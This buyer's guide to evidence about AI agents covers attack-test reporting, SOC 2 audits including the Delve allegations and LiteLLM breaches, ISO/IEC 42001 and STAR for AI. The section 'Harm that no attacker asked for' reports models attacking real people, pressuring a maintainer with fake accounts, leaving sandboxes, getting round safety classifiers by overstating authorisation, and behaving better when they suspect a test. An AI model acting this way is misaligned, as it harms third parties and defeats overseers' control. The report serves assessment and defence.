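
Announcements of AIUC-1, a certificate for individual agents, give test counts, but a count means little without the details of the tests. A usable report covers at least the following:

- What the attackers knew, and their budget in time, money and computing power. One of the 12 defences, MELON, let through 76% of attacks from a search that knew nothing about it and 95% once the attackers knew how it worked. The length of the conversation matters as well. In tests of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, which VentureBeat cites, the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get around a model's rules) rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when attackers could continue over several turns.
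- The tools and safeguards that the agent had during the test. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a graphical interface and 0.0% when it called tools directly. An invoice agent that clicks through the bank's website is therefore a different case from one that sends the bank structured requests.
- The number of attempts per scenario, and whether the success rate counts attempts or scenarios. A supplier that reports only the average can hide one scenario that fails every time. For the invoice agent, the buyer would want a separate line for payments to new accounts.
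- How the testers decided that an attack had succeeded. "Money left the test account" is something that ordinary code can check. If a language model did the grading, a person should have reviewed a sample, because the grader can itself be fooled. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. The report should also make clear whether an attack that the user would have noticed counts as a failure.
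- The exact version of the model and of everything around it. This is harder than it sounds. In Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answered 23% of the time, including about half of the coding runs, because Anthropic's classifiers had handed those requests over.
- Every successful attack, what the supplier changed afterwards, and the results of a retest. The retest should include new attacks. Blocking the one email that worked is easy and may leave the weakness in place, and in the EchoLeak case Microsoft found further problems a month after its first attempt at a fix.

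Few suppliers will hand over working attacks, and they have good reason not to while other customers are still exposed. A summary of each attack, with the date of the fix, is usually enough. If a supplier reports no successful attacks, the buyer should check how many attempts the testers made. Against the strongest model in Gray Swan's competition, attackers failed about 199 times out of 200, so a tester who stopped after 50 attempts would probably have found nothing.

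### Harm that no attacker asked for

In all of these tests, someone tries to trick the agent. An agent can pass them and still do harm on its own initiative, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the summer of 2026. In its June system card, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, but seven weeks later it was attacking third parties.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by the agents against real people and organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports 19 such attacks, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, includes a case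 in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found that no harm had resulted.

The incident is weak evidence about how often an office agent would do something similar, because the conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without its normal safeguards against hacking, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms. A company that uses the model to pay invoices would have those safeguards on and would not ask it to hack anything.

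The test is better evidence about why such attacks happen. To check whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought it was in an exercise, AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall. Mistaking reality for an exercise is a plausible explanation for four other incidents. Anthropic found that testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. When asked separately, Mythos 5 often answered that an attack like the one in AISI's scenario would be harmful, so a buyer can't rely on an agent's answers about what it would do.

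Anthropic tests for a milder form of this behaviour by giving a model more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off environment). Most of the tasks are impossible without leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate of sandbox-breaking fell by a little under half, while the success rate of prompt injection within 15 attempts fell by 85%. Because the two rates improve at different paces, a good result on one is a poor guide to the other.

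A buyer can run a small version of this test on the invoice agent, without an attacker, by giving it a legitimate task that it can't complete within its authority. For example, a genuine supplier has changed banks, the account-number check rejects the payment, and the invoice is due today. The agent should stop and ask an employee. The buyer repeats the test a few hundred times with different obstacles and counts how often the agent splits the payment, edits the supplier's record or uses another user's login.

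A clean result in these tests deserves even more caution than one in tests with an attacker, because the model may behave better when it suspects a test. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario but also said more often that they were being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said this more than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this suspicion makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) also warns that finding no failures in OpenAI's alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

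Records from real use avoid some of this problem. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very occasionally, the model started other agents with the checks turned off. In each case it was trying to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, but a company whose agents produce a million responses a month could still see up to 100 cases. The supplier of an invoice agent should be able to give its own figure and explain how it would detect such cases.

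## SOC 2 reports, the LiteLLM compromise and the Delve allegations

Large companies commonly ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's opinion on the controls that protect customers' data. In March 2026, two events made these reports look less reliable. An anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, of mass-producing audit conclusions. Days later, attackers put malware into LiteLLM, popular AI software whose maker had used Delve. A bad audit may not explain the breach, because attackers breached LiteLLM again in October, six weeks after its maker announced a new report prepared with a different platform and an independent auditor.

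### How an accountant arrives at an opinion

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2. A company first chooses which of the five categories of the AICPA's trust services criteria its report will cover: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation), confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The criteria are general goals, such as limiting access to people who need it, and the company picks its own controls to meet them. For example, the invoice agent's supplier might require two engineers to approve every change to the agent's code.

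Management then writes a description of the system and signs an assertion that it is accurate. The description sets the boundary of the audit. It can leave out ("carve out") the controls of an outside provider such as a cloud host.

Next, a certified public accountant (CPA) from an independent firm examines the controls. A Type 1 report covers only their design, while a Type 2 report also covers their operation. For a Type 2 report, the CPA might pick 25 of the year's 400 code changes and check that each has two approvals. If a change has only one, the CPA records an exception. If a control was never used, such as a procedure for security incidents in a year without any, the CPA notes that they could not test it.

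The CPA forms an opinion last, though it appears at the front of the report. The opinion is unqualified if the controls met the criteria, qualified if they met them except for stated problems, and adverse if they did not meet them. The CPA can also decline to give an opinion. The opinion may be unqualified despite a few exceptions, so someone who reads only the first pages can miss them.

CPA firms also undergo peer review, normally every three years, in which outside accountants examine a sample of the firm's work. These reviewers assess the audit firm but don't repeat the tests on its clients.

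A SOC 2 report is an attestation, not a certificate, although suppliers often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". Suppliers can be certified to ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and that certification also requires an independent audit.

### What SOC 2 leaves out about an agent

A clean Type 2 report on the invoice agent's supplier could give a buyer good reason to believe that only authorised staff can change the agent's permissions and that departing employees lose their access. It would not normally show how often hidden text in an invoice leads to a payment, because the criteria don't require anyone to measure that.

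The supplier could add a control, such as running 500 prompt-injection tests before each release. The auditor would check that the supplier ran the tests, but unless the control also set a pass mark, the agent could fail 50 of them without the auditor reporting an exception. Processing integrity is the category closest to an agent's behaviour, since an unauthorised payment is a processing error, but the supplier can leave it out. The AICPA is collaborating with AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate for agents, but a SOC 2 report alone is evidence about the organisation supplying the agent.

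A buyer may also learn little from a SOC 2 report about the outside software that the agent needs. Many agents reach their models through a gateway, a program that passes requests to whichever model the developer has chosen. The gateway holds the keys to the company's accounts with AI providers, so an attacker who breaks into it can steal them all.

### The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway to more than 100 models. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* put its downloads at over 95 million a month. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public library of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The malware in version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python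 started, even if nobody opened LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, traced the attack to a security tool. The steps, as far as LiteLLM and outside researchers could reconstruct them, were these:

1. On 19 March attackers published malicious releases of Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws.
2. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without fixing ("pinning") the version, so it picked up a malicious release.
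3. All the build steps shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The scanner could therefore read them.
4. The attackers used a stolen password to upload their own versions straight to PyPI, without going through LiteLLM's build process.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC until PyPI quarantined them. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts the quarantine at around 11:25, or about 45 minutes later. Some reports gave about three hours. People could probably download the packages for only 40 to 45 minutes, though they weren't completely deleted until 16:00. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed or upgraded it before then to check their systems.

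The attack did a lot of damage in 40 minutes. In August the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A domain's presence in the archive doesn't establish that anyone used the stolen data against that company. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) says only that the credentials may have been exposed.

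Users of LiteLLM's cloud service and official Docker image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs) were safe because neither relied on the malicious PyPI releases. Companies that had pinned an older version were also safe.

### The reports LiteLLM had at the time

TechInformed found that, at the time of the attack, LiteLLM's enterprise page described the company as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified, while another LiteLLM page offered buyers Type I, Type II and ISO 27001 reports. The two pages are compatible if LiteLLM obtained the Type I report first. An older version of its security page, *Data Privacy and Security* (2025), supports this order, since in March 2025 it listed Type I as complete and Type II as due by 15 April. LiteLLM therefore probably had both reports, though these are the company's own statements.

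Delve had handled LiteLLM's certification work, according to Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* and a TechCrunch report that TechInformed cites. Delve is a compliance platform whose software helps other companies write security policies, collect evidence of their controls and prepare for an audit.

### The allegations against Delve

The accusations come from *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), an anonymous post by someone who worked for one of Delve's customers. In December 2025, hundreds of customers were told by email that a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to their confidential audit reports. The author and people at other customers then analysed 575 of the leaked files, 494 of which were SOC 2 reports.

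One sentence about scanning devices for threats appeared in 493 of the 494 reports, and a sentence with a grammatical error appeared in 492. These figures count shared sentences and don't show that the reports were almost entirely identical. The sentences came from the system description, where some repetition is innocent because a platform may give all its customers the same template.

Repetition in the auditor's part of the report is more serious. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents", with the same missing word. All 259 also reported no significant changes to key staff and no departing customers. The conclusion for the cybersecurity insurance control was about cyber incidents, not whether the company was insured.

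The absence of incidents is the least surprising of these. If each company had a 99% chance of getting through its audit period without a reportable incident, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7% (0.99^259). But if each had a 90% chance of no significant staff change, the chance that all 259 had none would be about one in 700 billion. Either the wording came from a template or the auditors defined "significant" very unusually.

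*Delve* also describes draft reports that contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion before the customer had supplied a description of its company. If auditors signed such drafts without doing the tests, the opinions were false. If they treated the text as a placeholder, did their own work and corrected it, the drafts would be sloppy but the final reports could still be sound. The drafts alone can't show which happened, so a better test would be to compare the final reports with the auditors' working papers.

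The author's own experience, if accurate, supports the worse explanation. Delve's platform supplied ready-made board minutes and a standard list of ten risks, and marked training and device checks as complete for employees who had never done them. It also published a page on which the customer claimed to have had a penetration test (a staged attack on its systems) that never took place. The negotiated price for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test was $6,000, which would have left at most $30 an hour for the testers.

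The author is anonymous, so nobody can question them in the usual way, and their admission that the company knowingly adopted untrue policies also weakens their credibility. But publishing the leaked files let others check the counts.

Delve denies the allegations. After the leak, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers by email that the claims were falsified and their reports were valid. He acknowledged that human error had made public a document with links to draft audit reports. On 20 March 2026 Delve said that it did not conduct audits or issue "fake" SOC 2 reports, and that only independent licensed auditors issued the final reports and opinions. Four days later it offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests, TechInformed reported. Delve could have had reason to make this offer whether or not the allegations were true.

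These are allegations by a customer, not findings by a court, regulator or professional body. They concern Delve's customers in general, so they are a reason to distrust LiteLLM's old reports but do not show that those reports were false.

### Where a compliance platform's role should end

AICPA rules require an auditor to be independent in fact and in appearance. A compliance platform can draft policies, collect settings from a cloud account and organise the evidence without compromising the auditor's independence, but the auditor has to choose the tests, judge the evidence and write the conclusions. If the platform does those jobs, the company that helped build the controls is also evaluating them.

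Delve's answer that outside auditors sign the final reports therefore addresses only part of the accusation. An outside auditor that gets most of its clients through a platform has a reason not to fail them. According to *Delve*, more than 99% of the platform's customers in the preceding six months had used one of two audit firms. Delve says customers can bring their own auditor. That would remove the auditor's dependence on the platform, provided the customer finds the auditor without Delve's help and the auditor designs the tests.

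### A new auditor and a second breach

On 30 March LiteLLM announced that it would seek SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 again, this time with Vanta, another compliance platform, and independent auditors. It also rebuilt its release process. On 8 September, LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* described the recertification as complete but mentioned only SOC 2. The November 2026 version of LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* also listed SOC 2 Type II but no ISO 27001 certificate, so a buyer who needs one should ask whether LiteLLM has it.

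On 21 October attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, through the project's own release system. It was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. This time the official Docker images carried the malware too, and they were available until 14:20. Customers using LiteLLM's private registry were unaffected. The security firm Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). Some were probably automated and repeated, so the number of affected companies may be much smaller.

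LiteLLM first suspected that the attackers had used a recently patched flaw. Two days later it published *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), which gave a different explanation. On 27 May someone had accidentally put the master key to an internal agent platform in a public code repository. LiteLLM noticed quickly and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October the attackers used it to enter the platform, where they found a login token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. LiteLLM's agents had been using this token to submit code changes, though it gave them far more permissions than they needed.

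The attackers used the owner's token to obtain two engineers' tokens. They tried to redirect the release system to a malicious copy of the code, but strict approval rules blocked the change. They then used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

As a further safeguard, a special account tied to one device in LiteLLM's office normally had to approve every release. That same week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to ship fixes faster, so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attackers used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attackers remove the original rule anyway, but this would have left more obvious traces.

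IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the protections LiteLLM had added since March, including signed images and a private repository for releases. The release system also signed the malicious images, because it was running normally but on the wrong code. LiteLLM later publicly explained why its hardening after March had not prevented the October attack.

### Why a breach doesn't prove that an audit was false

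LiteLLM's two breaches are weak evidence against Delve because the second happened after LiteLLM had replaced Delve. A company can have a clean SOC 2 report and still be breached for several reasons, and each calls for a different response from the buyer.

| What went wrong | Example | What the buyer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The report was false | An auditor signs conclusions without testing the controls, as deepdelver alleges | Question the auditor and stop relying on the report |
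| The report was true but its scope was narrow | An audit covers the supplier's cloud service, and the attack comes through its public downloads | Read the system description and ask for evidence on the missing part |
| The control was sound but attackers beat it | LiteLLM's approval rules blocked a malicious change until the attackers used an owner's token | Ask for adversarial tests and limits on the damage |
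| The control lapsed | LiteLLM did not revoke the master key, and relaxed its release rule | Ask what has changed since the audit, and who may suspend a control |

The March attack could have happened even if LiteLLM's SOC 2 report had been accurate. Suppose LiteLLM had listed "we scan our software for known flaws" among its controls. An honest auditor would have found regular scans and recorded no exception, even though the attackers got in through the scanner. A better auditor might have questioned the unpinned scanner and the shared passwords. Such a weakness could come up under CC 9.2, the SOC 2 criterion for managing vendor risks. But CC 9.2 doesn't require a company to pin every tool, so much would have depended on which controls LiteLLM chose and how curious the auditor was.

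In October an honest audit could easily have missed the forgotten key. If a company marked 100 keys for revocation during the audit period and revoked 99, an auditor who sampled 25 would have a 25% chance of finding the failure. An audit finished by 8 September also could not have covered a rule that the company relaxed in the week of the attack.

A breach should still lower a buyer's confidence in a report, though usually not by much. If one report in ten is false, and companies with false reports are twice as likely to suffer a breach, then 18% of breached companies would have false reports (0.2 / 1.1), compared with 10% of all companies. These numbers are invented, but they show why the cause of a breach is more informative than the fact that one occurred. One company's history can't show whether certified companies have fewer breaches on average.

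### The AICPA's response

The AICPA changed how it checks SOC 2 auditors in the spring of 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes an alert to peer reviewers that May. In it, the AICPA warns that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough, because templated work may be obvious only across several reports. If timelines look unreasonable or there are other signs of risk, reviewers should respond, possibly by selecting about five engagements from different partners at the audit firm. They would compare these reports with one another and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and tests.

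If the work fails to meet professional standards in a material way, reviewers class it as "nonconforming". The audit firm may then receive a worse peer review report, and may have to change its quality system or let an outsider review its completed work. The AICPA planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews on 1 June, and to have specialists re-examine some reviewers' conclusions.

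Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice president for ethics and firm quality, said that some firms were "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms". The Journal of Accountancy article names no platform, so it isn't a finding against Delve, but it confirms that the profession regards templated audits as a real risk. The new checks should catch crude copying. They will be slower to help individual buyers, because a firm that was peer reviewed recently may not be reviewed again for two years, and its clients will use its reports in the meantime.

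### How a buyer can spot a templated report

A company with many suppliers probably has several SOC 2 reports on file, so it can do a version of the AICPA's comparison itself. It should compare the tests and results in two reports from the same audit firm. Similar policies are little cause for concern, and shared legal wording in the opinions is none if the wording is standard. The same sample sizes for a company of 12 people and one of 900, or the same spelling mistake in the auditor's conclusions in both reports, would be much harder to explain.

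Statements that nothing happened are worth checking against public facts. For example, LiteLLM published an incident report dated 18 March 2026 about a fault that could expose customers' API keys in logs. If a SOC 2 report covering that date stated that LiteLLM had no security incidents, the buyer should ask the auditor why. A statement that there were no staff changes is even easier to check, because companies announce new executives. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* similarly suggests that "zero incidents" across dozens of organisations should prompt scrutiny.

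Dates can also reveal a templated report. A supplier starting from scratch can't complete a Type 2 report in a few days, because its controls have to operate for months first. If the supplier signed up with a compliance platform in June and had a report covering January to June, someone needs to explain where the evidence for the earlier months came from.

The buyer should also identify the CPA firm, confirm its licence and latest peer review, and ask who introduced the firm to the supplier and who wrote the tests. A supplier that used a platform has no reason to withhold these answers, and its auditor should be able to explain at least one test specific to that supplier.

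A buyer may learn more by asking for the documents behind the report than from any of these checks. According to deepdelver, many large customers never opened the company's report, but others asked for its penetration test and latest risk assessment. The company had no penetration test and only Delve's standard risk assessment, and it lost several deals while it tried to do the work properly. For the invoice agent, a buyer could ask for the log of changes to the agent's permissions, the approvals for three changes the buyer picks, and proof that the last key the supplier marked for revocation no longer works.

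## ISO/IEC 42001 and the STAR for AI registry

A supplier can get a clean SOC 2 report without the auditor examining how it manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for managing AI, and suppliers of agents now advertise their certification. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*, for example, names its agent product, Agentforce. But the certificate covers an organisation's AI management system, not its products. A company can hold one while its agent has a serious flaw, as Microsoft did with Copilot in spring 2025.

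### What the standard requires

According to the audit firm Schellman, clauses 1 to 3 of the standard are background and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. To meet these, the invoice agent's supplier has to decide which of its AI activities the management system covers, adopt a policy, assess the risks, train its staff, carry out its plans, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

Sigman (2025), who audits companies for Schellman, writes in *ISO 42001* that an annex to the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The objectives include assessing the impacts of AI systems, managing data, and dealing with customers and outside suppliers. These are reference controls, so a company can leave some out if it gives a reason. It records its choices in a statement of applicability.

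As with SOC 2, the company also decides how demanding each control is, and the standard sets no maximum attack success rate.

According to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certified organisation could be a single department, or a company that has its procedures in place but is not yet fully operational. A certificate for such a company would be mostly design evidence. The consortium also notes that the standard focuses on organisations, whereas the EU AI Act regulates individual AI systems.

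### From scoping to surveillance

Certifiers have rules of their own. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for AI. India's accreditation body reproduces much of both in a checklist for certifiers, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). For the invoice agent's supplier, the process would go like this:

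1. **Scoping.** The supplier proposes what the certificate should cover and discloses any consultant who helped it prepare. The certifier has to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks of the AI system. If the invoice agent is in scope, the supplier shouldn't be able to leave out payments.
2. **Stage 1.** Auditors read the supplier's policies and risk assessments to judge the system's design and whether the supplier is ready for a full audit. Sigman puts this at one or two days.
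3. **Stage 2.** Over one to three weeks, auditors interview staff, watch them work and sample records, to see whether the supplier follows its own procedures.
4. **Decision.** Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The supplier must already have corrected any major failure to meet the standard, but for a minor one a plan is enough.
5. **Surveillance.** The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a calendar year for a shorter audit, the first time within 12 months of the decision, and do a full one before the certificate expires.

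An auditor who spent three working weeks only on the 38 controls would have about three hours per control to cover every product in scope. The supplier can also declare some material, such as source code, too confidential to show. The certifier then has to decide whether it can audit adequately without that material.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor needs at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training in this kind of audit. The rules for selecting auditors do not mention experience attacking AI systems. An auditor who meets these rules can confirm that the supplier ran its red-team tests, but may not be able to tell whether the tests were any good.

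The supplier must promptly tell its certifier about changes that may affect the management system, such as new owners, different key staff or major process changes. The examples NABCB reproduces don't include a new model inside the agent, and a supplier could reasonably conclude that its management system had not changed. The certifier might then not learn of the new model until the next annual audit.

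### Who vouches for the certifier

A certificate alone doesn't prove that an organisation was properly certified, because anyone can print one. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to be the first with ISO/IEC 42001 certification when the final draft of the standard was not yet out. ISO can't settle such claims by itself, since it neither certifies companies nor accredits certifiers, as ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* explains.

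National or regional bodies accredit certifiers. According to Bell (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, a firm called Mastermind certified Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the International Accreditation Service (IAS) had accredited Mastermind. To accredit a certifier, an accreditation body reviews its procedures and the competence of its staff, and watches it carry out an audit. Sigman says the accreditation body repeats this process every year.

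Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against the standard ISO/IEC 17011 (International Accreditation Forum [IAF], 2025). Those that pass can sign an arrangement to recognise one another's work, so that, for example, a certificate issued under Indian accreditation counts in Germany. The IAF ran this arrangement for certifiers until Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced it on 1 January 2026, according to Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). Certificates may carry the old IAF mark until about January 2029, so the mark alone is no reason for suspicion.

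An accredited certifier must also follow rules on independence. It may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security or risk, or run their internal audits. It may not suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper through a particular consultancy, and it must treat referral commissions as a possible threat to its impartiality. These rules address the kind of dependence between platform and auditor that deepdelver alleged in the Delve case. The most basic conflict remains, because the supplier still chooses and pays the certifier, but an accredited certifier that sells easy certificates risks losing its accreditation.

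### How to verify a certificate

A buyer should start by finding the names of the certifier and the accreditation body. The accreditation body can confirm whether the certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, since it may be accredited only for an older standard such as ISO/IEC 27001. The accreditation body should also be a signatory to Global ACI's arrangement.

The next step is to look for the certificate in CertSearch, a global database that contains only accredited certificates. A certificate listed there with the right company, scope and dates is probably genuine, but an unlisted one may be genuine too, because accreditation bodies disagree about whether certifiers must upload their certificates. IAF (2025) describes a rule requiring them to, and UKAS's *Activation of CertSearch Account* (2024) reminded certifiers under British accreditation to comply. Germany's accreditation body,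 DAkkS, does not enforce the rule. Its *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* warns that uploading may breach confidentiality requirements and lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the particularly sensitive programmes.

If the certificate is missing, the buyer can ask the certifier, which normally has to confirm a certificate's status and scope on request. If the certifier names no accreditation body, or the body it names has no record of the certifier, the buyer should treat the certificate as unaccredited. The audit may still have been careful, but no accreditation body has checked the certifier.

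A buyer can also avoid the problem by requiring accredited certification in the contract. Global ACI offers a model clause requiring certificates from certifiers that a Global ACI signatory has accredited "for the relevant standard and scope".

### One certificate, line by line

Automation Anywhere is a Californian company that sells automation software, including AI agents. The audit firm A-LIGN certified it in October 2025 and issued a two-page *Certificate of Registration* (2025).

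| Line of the certificate | What a buyer learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Object: an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | A-LIGN audited how the company manages AI | Whether any product resists attack |
| Products: all AI-based automation products delivered to customers, including agents | The company did not leave its agents out | Which releases, with which tools |
| Models: the company's own, and others through Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex and Amazon's services | The management system covers outside models too | Which models, and how each responds to malicious text |
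| Hosting: cloud environments that the company manages on Amazon's and Google's infrastructure | The company's own cloud service is in scope | Any copy that a customer hosts itself |
| Location: the San Jose headquarters, including development, security and support | Which teams took part | Work done at other offices |
| Statement of applicability: version 1.2, 4 June 2025 | Which document to ask for | Which controls the company chose |
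| Dates: 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028 | The certificate has not expired | Whether the first surveillance audit, due by 21 October 2026, took place, and what it found |

The scope is broad, which is to the company's credit. The certificate has a harmless misprint in the number of the standard for certifiers ("170201-1"). It also refers to an accreditation mark without naming the accreditation body, so a buyer who can't identify the mark should ask A-LIGN.

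In the small print, A-LIGN states that the certificate does not imply that the company's products are certified. ISO/IEC 42006 requires such a statement, and LL-C's *Certificate* (2026), for the Danish company Auditdata, has one too. Auditdata's certificate covers its use of AI to develop and run its products, in consulting and in its internal processes. Both companies can truthfully advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but only Automation Anywhere's certificate specifically covers agents that it sells.

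Advertisements often describe certification less carefully than the certificates do. *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system* (Elmer, 2025) says the certificate validates that ServiceNow's "AI capabilities meet rigorous standards and requirements". A footnote limits the scope to the management system that supports those capabilities. Buyers should rely on the footnote, because certifiers are supposed to stop clients from implying that a product is certified.

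A certificate also applies only to the company that holds it. AWS has one that covers Amazon Bedrock, a service on which other companies build AI applications, and AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. A start-up that builds an invoice agent on Bedrock can't claim that certificate for its own agent.

Automation Anywhere's certificate is good evidence that the company has procedures for AI risk, that they apply to its agents, and that staff mostly followed them when A-LIGN audited the company. An attacker could still trick one of those agents even if all of this is true.

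### Whether a management system helps as products change

Defenders of the standard can reply that attack tests go out of date much faster than a management system does. For example, Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that after the first certification Microsoft made GPT-5 the default model, added Anthropic's Claude models as an option and brought a third product, Copilot Studio, into the management system. A red-team report on the March 2025 Copilot would provide little evidence about the new version, but a procedure that requires a security review before Microsoft adds an outside company's models applies to every such addition.

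LiteLLM's second breach also supports this reply. A management system should catch lapses like the unrevoked key and the relaxed release rule, because it requires someone to follow up on corrections and review changes to controls. No test of a model's resistance to prompt injection would have found either problem.

The reply is much less convincing for flaws that nobody has discovered yet, or that a company is slow to repair. When Bell announced Copilot's certification on 25 March 2025, Microsoft had known about EchoLeak since January but had not finished repairing it. The auditors may not have made a mistake, since a company can follow its procedure for reported flaws before it has repaired them all. In May 2026 Help Net Security reported that a second audit had found no failures and suggested no improvements, and SearchLeak became public the following month.

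The two flaws in Copilot show that a clean audit is a poor predictor of whether the next attack will work. They don't show that certification makes no difference, because Copilot might have had more flaws without it. The certificate is better evidence that the supplier will retest the agent after a change, but the buyer still needs the test results. Microsoft also lets customers read its audit report, which is more useful than the certificate. Other suppliers could provide theirs, along with a record of their latest model change and the tests that followed it.

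A missing certificate is weak evidence too. As of July 2026, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701 for its enterprise products, but not ISO/IEC 42001. The missing certificate is no reason to think OpenAI's agents are easier to hijack.

### STAR for AI, with and without an auditor

The Cloud Security Alliance, a US non-profit, publishes self-assessments and the results of independent audits in one public registry. Its programme for AI services, STAR for AI, uses a list of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 areas, with 320 questions, according to the audit firm behind Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*. Suppliers answer the questions in a standard form, the AI-CAIQ. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out the levels:

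| Level | What the supplier needs | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Its own answers to the AI-CAIQ | No outside auditor |
| Level 1 with the "Valid-AI-ted" badge | Answers that pass an automated assessment | The Alliance's software |
| Level 2 | Answers that pass the same assessment, plus certification to ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 or both, or a SOC 2 report | The software, and an independent auditor |

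Suppose the invoice agent's supplier writes that an employee approves every payment to a new account. At Level 1 the buyer has only that statement to rely on. The software can flag a vague or incomplete answer, but it presumably can't distinguish a well-written false answer from a true one, since it works from what the supplier submits. An auditor can check the statement by asking to see the approvals.

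It is less clear whether the auditor did so. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, when Level 2 began on 20 November 2025, a supplier needed an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and an automated score. A human auditor had examined the management system, but the security answers needed only the automated score. The Alliance now describes the extra controls on the ISO/IEC 42001 route as "implemented and assessed". The Alliance's October guide, *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026), also requires the auditor, not the supplier, to submit certificates. That should make false entries harder to submit, but a buyer should still ask the auditor which AI-CAIQ answers they tested and for which product.

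Suppliers can also earn the same Level 2 badge through different audits. A supplier that qualified through ISO/IEC 27001 has had its information security audited but may never have had its AI management system audited.

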